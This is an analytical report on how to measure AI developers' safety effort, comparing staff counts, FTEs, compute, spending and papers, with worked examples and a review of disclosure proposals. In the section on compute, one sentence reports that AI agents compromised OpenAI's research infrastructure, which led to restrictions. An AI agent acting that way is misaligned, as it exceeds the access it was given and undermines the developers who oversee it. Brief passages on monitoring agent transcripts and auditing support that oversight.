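| Period | Median AI use per day | The same rate for 250 days |
|---|---|---|
| Late March 2026 | $14 | $3,500 |
| July 2026 | $162 | about $40,000 |
| Mid-August 2026 | over $600 | over $150,000 |
| Reported in November 2026 | $2,400 | $600,000 |

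Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that usage has recently doubled about once a month. If it had doubled monthly for a year and ended at $2,400 a day, the researcher's total for that year would be only about $100,000. Another year of doubling would bring the next annual total to over $400 million per researcher, so the growth has to slow soon.

Multiplying the median by the number of researchers would also give the wrong total. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reach $23,000 a day. If one researcher in ten used that much and the others used $2,400 each, the average would be about $4,500, nearly twice the median. OpenAI also calls everyone in its research organisation a "researcher", including managers and people who build infrastructure.

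#### Why list price overstates the cost

OpenAI doesn't pay the list price it charges customers when it uses its own models. That price has to cover sales costs, profit and some of the cost of training the model, as well as chips and electricity. If running a model cost OpenAI 40% of the list price, the median researcher's yearly bill would be $240,000 instead of $600,000.

The list price is still useful for a company that is short of chips. If OpenAI could have sold the capacity to customers, it gave up close to the list price by letting researchers use it. But an unreleased model has no list price, and researchers at a leading developer may prefer unreleased models.

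### METR's outside assessment of Anthropic

Heavy use of AI doesn't show how much it speeds up research. The best outside evidence on that comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data that outsiders rarely see. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work for about eleven weeks. METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

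METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could plausibly be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR's main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results into one score. That score was rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4.

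METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. The rest could have come from more compute or more staff, for example. If the overall rate has doubled, Anthropic would have sped up to 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help, and AI multiplied that by about 1.7.

METR took no payment from Anthropic. But Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR accepts access and free tokens (units of text that a model reads or writes) from the companies it works with. METR also needed Anthropic's permission to publish.

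#### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR also listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

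Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anyone who wants to count agents as research labour would need that analysis, because doubling the number of agents may add very little if compute or human review already limits progress.

The public and private versions of an earlier Anthropic report show how much a redaction can matter. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company called it plausible that the true figure was more than double. METR used figures from the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic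 risks from the models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR's estimate is still much stronger evidence than a company's own survey of its staff. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on such a survey, citing its sample size, its wording and how hard it is for people to judge how much AI speeds them up. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that almost all the evidence on automated AI research comes from patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies.

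### How many researchers a speed-up is worth

One could try to convert METR's estimate into people by asking how much extra labour would have doubled the rate of progress. In Tadepalli's model, where labour has an exponent of 0.55, the answer with compute held fixed is:

2^(1 ÷ 0.55) = about 3.5 times the labour

Other estimates are higher. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the author guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. The post also discusses two even higher estimates, about 8 times from the AI Futures Project's model and roughly 40 times from a statement by Anthropic. The author thinks the second is far too high.

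| Basis | Labour needed to double progress |
|---|---|
| Tadepalli's model | 3.5 times |
| Redwood Research's guess | about 5 times |
| AI Futures Project's model | about 8 times |
| Anthropic's statement | about 40 times |

A team of 100 whose progress had doubled could therefore claim the labour of 350 to 4,000 people. These estimates don't measure quite the same thing, because making researchers faster is different from hiring more of them. But the range is wide enough for a company to choose almost any human-equivalent headcount it likes.

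The conversion would be even less reliable for safety teams. METR measured how fast models were improving on well-specified tasks, and a company could double that rate without making faster progress on safety research.

### What could replace a staff count

#### Agents as staff

The simplest replacement is to add agents to the headcount. OpenAI comes close to this by measuring how long agents run. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. Until June, agents had run for less time in total than people had worked.

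Tunguz points out that one agent running around the clock supplies three of these workdays a day. If it also ran at weekends, it would supply 168 hours a week, 4.2 times a person's 40. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 is therefore equivalent to less than one agent per researcher running non-stop.

Running time also includes wasted time. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that the figure doesn't measure discoveries, successful experiments or productivity. An agent that repeats the same mistake all night adds as much to the figure as one that spends the night finding a serious flaw in a model.

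Counting agents would be worse. An agent can start subagents to handle parts of its task, and OpenAI includes these when it measures how many agents researchers run at once. A company could double its count by splitting each task between two subagents. If 1% of the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's platform were doing safety work, they would outnumber the 40 human safety researchers McAleese estimates work there by more than seven to one. Nobody could say whether the agents did more work than the researchers.

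#### Tokens and money

A company can log tokens automatically, and they are easier to define than agents. But they are also easy to waste. IT之家 reports that earlier in 2026 some companies ranked employees by how much AI they used, and staff responded by "tokenmaxxing", or using as much AI as possible with little regard for the results.

Token counts also give more weight to some kinds of work than others. OpenAI sorted its researchers' tokens by activity and found that very few went to high-level planning and many went to research and infrastructure code. Deciding which safety problem to study may matter more than any of the code that follows, but it would hardly affect the token count.

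Measuring in dollars at least gives more weight to an expensive model than to a cheap one. A company could add the price of its AI use to researchers' pay and report a single labour budget. For OpenAI's median researcher, that might be $500,000 of pay plus $600,000 of AI at list price. But the company would have to subtract the AI from its compute spending to avoid counting the same chips twice. A price cut would also shrink the labour budget even if the AI did the same amount of work, and a failed run costs as much as a successful one.

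#### Compute

Measuring compute avoids having to define an agent. Agents and the experiments they start both use chips, so total compute includes both. It can also show changes that a staff count would miss. On 20 July 2026 OpenAI restricted its training systems after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Until 6 August, most of the compute for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its new Astra models went to testing safety and security improvements, a change the company could make without hiring or moving anyone.

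A chip-hour spent running an agent isn't equivalent to a chip-hour spent training a model. An agent might use one hour to find a bug that would otherwise have ruined a thousand hours of training. To report safety's share of compute, a company would also have to trace each agent to the team that started it, because many teams may run agents on the same chips.

#### Completed tasks in human hours

A better measure of labour would count only the work that agents finish, and value each task by how long a skilled person would need to do it. OpenAI has much of the data needed for this. In October, its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks involving code for running models.

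Suppose researchers give agents 100 tasks of each kind. Each task would take a person three hours, and a researcher needs half an hour to check each result. If OpenAI's success rates applied to these tasks, the agents would save very different amounts of time depending on the kind of task.

| Kind of task | Tasks completed | Human hours of finished work | After 50 hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
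| Checking training runs | 79 | 237 | 187 |
| Research tasks overall | 46 | 138 | 88 |
| Code for running models | 25 | 75 | 25 |

If the agents ran for the same length of time in every case, all three rows would show the same number of agent-workdays. Counting completed tasks has the advantage of distinguishing between them.

The difficulty is deciding which tasks count as completed and how many hours each is worth. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success, and its September analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If many of those tasks had failed, the true success rates would be lower than reported. In that analysis, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, so crediting all those hours to the agent would count some human labour twice.

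Estimates of human time are weak too. In July, METR (2026) noted that most benchmarks of AI research ability either have no human results for comparison or have results only from people who worked for 8 or 40 hours. Studies that compare researchers with and without AI are hard to run well.

Even an accurate count of hours can exaggerate the value of the work. METR (2026) separated speed from value in its May survey of AI use because people give AI extra tasks that it does quickly but that they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth doing. A safety team whose agents wrote 500 minor tests could claim months of human labour for work that no manager would have paid a person to do.

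### Safety work that AI already does

OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says the system could also work on safety and alignment. Its Superalignment team had a similar plan in 2023. OpenAI also warns that it can't assume safety research will keep pace with capabilities.

Anthropic's automation index is a modest example of AI doing research meant to help outsiders oversee a developer. At ten minutes per task, a person would need 2,500 hours, or about one and a quarter FTEs, to examine the 15,000 sampled tasks. A staff count would include only the people who designed and supervised the study. The study produced a usable measure, but Claude was studying its own contribution to Anthropic's work, so an outside evaluator would need to check the measure before relying on it.

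Monitoring Anthropic's agents takes far more work. The company's review system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts every week. If a person needed five minutes for each, reading them all would take about 8,300 hours, the weekly work of about 208 full-time reviewers.

Anthropic would probably never have hired 208 people for this. Without AI, it might have checked a random sample of 1,000 transcripts, which would take two people. The system's human-equivalent labour is therefore 208 people if one counts the work it does, but two if one counts the work it replaces.

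## One company measured in every unit, and whether one unit can anchor a standard

Suppose an AI developer employs 1,000 research staff, each costing $1 million a year. A hundred of them do only safety work, and another 200 spend a quarter of their time on it. The company spends $9 billion a year on R&D compute and uses 6% of it for safety. It publishes 150 papers a year, 60 of them about safety. Every number is invented except the 6%, which EconoTimes reported as Anthropic's estimate for one week in July 2026.

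| Unit | Calculation | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated staff | 100 ÷ 1,000 | 10% |
| Anyone who does some safety work | 300 ÷ 1,000 | 30% |
| FTE | (100 + 200 × 0.25) ÷ 1,000 | 15% |
| R&D compute | $0.54 billion ÷ $9 billion | 6% |
| R&D spending | ($0.15 billion + $0.54 billion) ÷ $10 billion | 6.9% |
| Papers | 60 ÷ 150 | 40% |

The largest figure is nearly seven times the smallest, and all six are correct. Some are more useful together. Safety has 150 FTEs and $540 million of compute, or $3.6 million per FTE. The other 850 FTEs have $8.46 billion, or about $10 million each. An hour of safety research at this company gets roughly a third as much compute as an hour of other research. This may be because safety experiments are smaller, or because managers are refusing requests for chips, as OpenAI's managers reportedly did.

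### Changing one thing at a time

A good measure of effort should reflect changes in the safety work and nothing else. Each row below changes only one fact about the company.

| Change | Dedicated staff | Anyone involved | FTE | Compute | Money | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10% | 30% | 15% | 6% | 6.9% | 40% |
| Half the safety workload needs half the compute | 10% | 30% | 15% | 4.5% | 5.6% | 40% |
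| The company renames a 50-person team | 15% | 35% | 20% | 6% or 9% | 7.4% or 10.1% | 40% |
| Safety researchers split 30 papers in two | 10% | 30% | 15% | 6% | 6.9% | 50% |
| Everyone else does one day of safety testing | 10% | 100% | 15% | 6% | 6.9% | 40% |
| Compute for other research doubles | 10% | 30% | 15% | 3.1% | 3.7% | 40% |
| Chip prices fall by a third | 10% | 30% | 15% | 6% | 7.3% | 40% |

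In the second row, safety researchers find a way to halve the compute needed for half of their experiments. Those experiments used 3% of R&D compute and now use 1.5%, and the company gives the saved chips to capabilities teams. The safety share of compute falls from 6% to 4.5%, although the researchers do the same work. If they had kept the chips and run more of the experiments that now need less compute, they could have done 50% more work and still reported 6%.

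The renamed team trains models to follow instructions, which is mixed-purpose work, and uses 3% of R&D compute. Once the company calls it an alignment team, all three staff figures rise by five percentage points. The safety share of compute rises from 6% to 9% if the company sorts its computing jobs by team. If it sorts them by purpose, the share stays at 6% and only the team's pay moves into the safety budget.

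If each of the other 700 researchers spends one day a year on testing, that adds 3.5 FTEs, assuming 200 working days a year. This barely changes the FTE share, but it raises the count of people involved to the whole research staff. The OECD's rule of leaving out anyone who spends less than a tenth of the year on the work would remove all 700.

The last two rows vary the amount of compute and the price of chips separately. Doubling the compute for other research roughly halves safety's share of both compute and spending. Anyone worried about the balance between safety and capabilities would find that shift useful to know about, but it doesn't appear in the staff figures. Cheaper chips raise safety's share of spending without changing what anyone does, because pay becomes a larger part of the budget and safety has a larger share of pay than of compute.

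The units also differ in how much a real improvement costs. To raise safety's share of FTEs by one percentage point, the company would have to move ten researchers, who cost $10 million a year, to safety work. Raising the compute share by a point would take $90 million of chips away from other research, and raising the spending share by a point would take $100 million. Raising the share of papers by a point would take only about three more safety papers, so a company that wanted better figures as cheaply as possible would start there.

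### How the units compare

The table rates each unit against the five tests for a good measure. The ratings are rough judgements based on the cases.

| Unit | Tracks effort | Comparable | Checkable | Hard to game | Easy to collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Poor | Poor | Fair | Poor | Good |
| FTE | Fair | Fair | Poor without access | Fair | Fair |
| Money | Fair | Fair | Poor without access | Fair | Fair |
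| Compute | Fair | Fair | Good for totals, fair for the safety share | Fair | Fair |
| Papers | Poor | Poor | Good | Poor | Good |

Headcounts and paper counts are both easy to collect but hard to interpret precisely. Outside estimates of OpenAI's safety staff ranged from 15 to about 200, mostly because the estimators counted different jobs as safety work. Finke's count of Anthropic's publications missed posts that the company had put on a second website.

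FTE, money and compute are more meaningful measures, but outsiders have less access to them. For example, no outsider can work out Anthropic's safety budget from its accounts. Compute is the easiest to check because chips leave so many records, but this is fully true only of total compute. None of the three is truly hard to game, since each depends on a decision about which work counts as safety work.

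The best unit depends on the use. FTE suits a comparison that includes universities, charities and government institutes, most of which have few chips and publish no compute figures. Compute is the natural unit for enforcing a limit on capabilities research. A funder deciding where another $10 million would help needs spending figures. Checking a promise requires the unit it was made in, as with OpenAI's 20% pledge.

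FTE is probably the steadiest unit for following one company over several years, because chip prices and more efficient experiments don't affect it. That advantage will shrink as AI agents take over more of the research. As a unit, papers are most useful to someone who intends to read them.

### Compute as the anchor

Compute is the strongest candidate for an anchor, the one figure that every company would report in the same way and that regulators and journalists would treat as the main one.

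Part of compute's appeal is that it may be practical to verify. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, inspectors can already verify the amount and allocation of compute or will be able to soon. The brief adds that only a small number of companies have this computing power, so a few auditors could cover most of it. But the allocation it describes is between training models and running them, which is easier to determine than whether an experiment was for safety.

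Governments may also need the records for other reasons. Lifland argues that nearly every proposal for slowing AI development depends on knowing where the compute goes. Even a rule that only required companies to monitor their models would require that knowledge, because a company could switch off the monitoring on chips that auditors didn't know about. If auditors are going to check compute anyway, working out safety's share would take little extra work. Lifland says his overall confidence in these arguments is medium.

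Tadepalli points out that researchers without compute can't learn which of their ideas work. He estimates that after accounting for growth in Anthropic's research compute, AI explains less than half of the company's recent acceleration, compared with the 80% that METR guessed. He concludes that this favours rules that restrict R&D compute. If compute matters that much to progress in general, a safety programme with very little of it will probably fall behind, however good its staff are.

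The main argument against compute is that it gives almost no weight to work that needs little of it. Suppose 40 of the invented company's dedicated safety staff work on theory, policy and the interpretability of small models, and together use 0.1% of R&D compute. If the company moved all 40, and their chips, to capabilities work, safety's share of R&D compute would fall by only 0.1 percentage points.

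| Unit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| FTE | 15% | 11% |
| Money | 6.9% | 6.4% |
| Compute | 6% | 5.9% |

The company has lost more than a quarter of its safety labour, but the anchor has barely changed. A published figure rounded to the nearest percentage point wouldn't have changed at all. Worse, a company that wanted to save money without hurting its score would cut these people first.

Gan's model allows for some safety learning without dedicated compute. Westover and Sheffield's rule, however, is to ignore work that uses little compute, and applying it to safety effort would leave out all 40 people.

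### Money as the anchor

Measuring in dollars avoids some of this by putting people and chips on one scale. It can also include safety work that uses neither the company's staff nor its chips, such as an evaluation by an outside firm. If a company replaces researchers with AI agents, the cost of the agents stays in the budget. A reporting standard could also rely on existing finance departments, auditors and legal penalties for false accounts.

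For the invented company, though, money is mostly compute under another name:

0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 15% = 6.9%

Compute makes up 0.9 of R&D spending and pay makes up 0.1. Measuring in dollars therefore undercounts theory and policy work almost as much as measuring in compute does, and it adds problems with chip prices and internal charges.

Accountants could fix some of these problems by agreeing on rules. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) makes this point about laws that apply only to models above a certain development cost or amount of compute. Such thresholds are attractive because regulators can measure cost and compute early and outsiders can verify them, but the thresholds work only if clear standards define what to count. A safety budget needs the same rules, plus one for separating safety work from other work.

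### FTE as the anchor

FTE gives equal weight to a theorist and a person running large experiments. It also lets people compare a company with the rest of the field, and official statisticians have used it for decades. A company can't raise it much by involving hundreds of people for a day each.

The great weakness of an FTE anchor is that it can't show whether researchers have what they need. If the invented company cut safety's share of compute from 6% to 1%, safety's share of FTEs would still be 15%. An FTE anchor would not have revealed the Superalignment team's shortage of chips.

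Collecting the data is also harder than it looks. The time-tracking software that Chan and colleagues suggest would record activities such as writing code, analysing results and reviewing AI output, but researchers write code for both safety and capabilities projects. To get from 100 dedicated staff to 150 FTEs, the company would also need to record what the work was for.

### Combining people and compute in one formula

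A single index could respond to both people and chips. Tadepalli's equation, which he takes from a model by Ryan Greenblatt, gives this result for the invented company's shares:

0.15^0.55 × 0.06^0.45 = about 9.9%

The index is the progress the equation predicts from safety's people and chips alone, as a percentage of what it predicts from the company's whole research effort. If the company cut safety's compute to 1%, the index would drop to 4.4%, while the FTE share would stay at 15%. This sensitivity to compute is an advantage over the FTE share, and the index also gives people more weight than the money share does.

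The exponents may not suit safety research. With 0.8 for people and 0.2 for compute, the same company would score 12.5% instead of 9.9%. Companies whose safety teams had many people and few chips would argue for these exponents, and their rivals would argue for the original ones. The index would therefore add a dispute about exponents to the existing one about definitions.

### A small fixed set

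The alternative is to ask every company for the same few figures without combining them. The invented company's report for a year might look like this.

| Item | Figure | Total it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Safety FTEs | 150 (15%) | all research FTEs, averaged over the year |
| Safety compute | 6% | R&D compute over the year, without customer use or idle chips |
| Safety spending | $690 million (6.9%) | R&D spending in the same year |
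| Outputs | a list of papers, software tools and completed tests | none |

Each input covers a gap in the others. FTE includes the theorists, compute shows whether researchers have chips, and spending includes outside evaluators and other costs. The figures also have to be consistent. At $1 million a person, 150 FTEs cost $150 million, and 6% of a $9 billion compute bill is $540 million, for a total of $690 million. If the company reported $1.2 billion in safety spending, an auditor would know to ask about the other $510 million.

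The outputs should stay a list because adding them up would bring back the problems of counting papers. With a list, the company gains nothing by splitting a paper in two, since anyone who reads the titles will notice. It could describe confidential work in one line and show the details only to an auditor.

The set would also make some changes easier to interpret. If the compute share fell from 6% to 4.5% while FTEs and outputs stayed about the same, more efficient experiments would be a likely explanation. If outputs fell too, a reader could reasonably suspect that researchers were short of chips. This evidence would arrive late, because papers can appear long after the work, but the compute share alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

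#### What the set would still miss

Reporting more units doesn't solve the problem of definitions. If the invented company renamed its 50-person team and classified staff, compute and spending by team, its shares would rise to 20% of FTEs, 9% of compute and 10.1% of spending. All three would be too high for the same reason, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the error.

If the company reported mixed-purpose work on a separate line, the renamed team would appear there as 50 FTEs, 3% of compute and $320 million of spending, and the company would gain much less from renaming it.

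Companies could also keep quoting whichever figure looked best. The invented company would probably advertise its 15% of FTEs and give its 6% of compute only in the full report. A standard can't prevent that, but it would let a journalist find the other figure quickly.

#### How much the figures would reveal

Commercial secrecy is a more serious obstacle, and a little algebra shows why. A rival who knew the invented company's total staff, total R&D spending and safety figures could write two equations:

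1,000 × pay + compute bill = $10 billion

150 × pay + 0.06 × compute bill = $690 million

If safety researchers earn the same as everyone else and R&D has no costs besides pay and compute, average pay must be $1 million and the compute bill must be $9 billion. Readers would be able to work out both numbers even though the company hadn't published them.

Publishing only the percentages would reveal less. From the three shares, a rival could work out compute's part of R&D spending:

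(15 − 6.9) ÷ (15 − 6) = 0.9

That shows how the company divides its budget but not how large the budget is. Chan and colleagues rate this ratio as less sensitive than detailed compute use. A workable compromise might be to publish the shares and give the amounts to an auditor, though outsiders then couldn't tell whether 6% meant $5 million or $500 million.

For sensitive measures, Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, which could then publish industry-wide totals. Those totals would show whether safety effort was growing overall, but they wouldn't let anyone compare companies. If a total covered only two or three companies, each could subtract its own figure and learn a good deal about the others.

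Companies and auditors should agree beforehand on which figures will be public. METR found that some of what Anthropic redacted from its assessment was hard even to describe without revealing it. If the list of figures were already fixed, readers could easily see when one was missing.

### What published proposals would report

Several organisations have proposed sets of measures, though mostly for other purposes. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics to track how far AI has automated AI research and the effects of that automation. They argue that no single metric is enough and that the metrics can offset one another's weaknesses. They also want companies to compare how much AI speeds up safety research and capabilities research, for example by asking safety and pretraining teams the same survey questions.

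Their metrics would capture only part of the invented company's safety effort. Headcount by team would show the 100 dedicated staff but not the 50 FTEs from part-time contributors. The compute metric divides R&D by stage, such as pretraining, evaluation and experiments. None of those stages corresponds to safety, so a safety team's experiments would go in the same category as a capabilities team's.

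A 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a policy think tank, has a similar gap. IFP asks companies to publish five kinds of information, including changes in their human R&D staff, their use of AI for research and how they divide compute between tasks. The compute is again divided by stage. IFP thinks the public interest in this information outweighs the commercial risk, but it opposes requiring these disclosures by law. It would reserve legal mandates for matters such as risk management and incident reports.

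IFP also wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to write guidelines on managing rapid AI progress, including how to divide resources between capabilities research and work on monitoring, control and alignment. Without a figure for each of the two categories, the Center would struggle to tell whether a company followed such a guideline.

Anthropic's approach and Larsen and Dean's are most alike on compute. Of Anthropic's three measurements, only the breakdown of compute includes a figure for safety effort. Wheatley reports that Anthropic described its methods so that other developers could use them. Larsen and Dean's audited disclosures would give a similar percentage and describe a sample of projects, somewhat like the list of outputs. Neither proposal includes safety staff or spending.

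The Future of Life Institute bases its company scorecard partly on a survey. Sixteen of the 34 questions in the 2025 survey are about whistleblowing and six are about outside testing. The institute asks for the number of technical safety staff in one question, but doesn't ask for compute or spending. A panel of experts uses the answers and other evidence to assign letter grades, which the institute converts to numbers from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F.

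A grade can reflect things no unit measures, such as the quality of a company's safety plan, but it is much less useful for judging effort. In its December 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the best score in every domain and mentioned the company's "substantial investment in technical safety research", although Anthropic had not given the institute a staff figure.

| Proposal | Staff | Compute | Money | Outputs |
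|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 100 safety staff, from headcount by team | by stage, no safety share | compute is 90% of R&D spending | none |
| IFP | changes in total R&D staff | by stage, no safety share | none | none |
| Anthropic's measurements | none | 6% for safety | none | none |
| Larsen and Dean | none | about 6% for non-capabilities R&D | none | about 30 project descriptions |
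| Future of Life Institute | 100 technical safety FTEs | none | none | none |

The entries show what each proposal would record about the invented company's safety effort, assuming all its dedicated safety staff are technical and it does no narrow product research. No proposal would produce the 15% of FTEs or the 6.9% of spending. The scorecard's staff question and Anthropic's compute measurement would together cover much of the small set, but not part-time contributors or a safety budget.

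### Who could run a shared standard

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies hire outside organisations to collect the data using the same method, which would make the figures easier to compare and harder for companies to skew.

One of two possible homes for such a method is a safety standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would operate without government oversight. The three companies know best how their records work, and a definition they all accepted would be better than three separate ones. But they would be writing the rules for their own scores. A generous rule on mixed-purpose work would make all three look better, so outsiders should have a say in that rule in particular.

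Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that leading AI companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors sooner, by 31 December. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Auditors who monitor model safety don't necessarily see payroll records or logs of computing jobs. Each company would have to write that access into the auditor's contract before anyone could check its safety FTEs, compute or spending.
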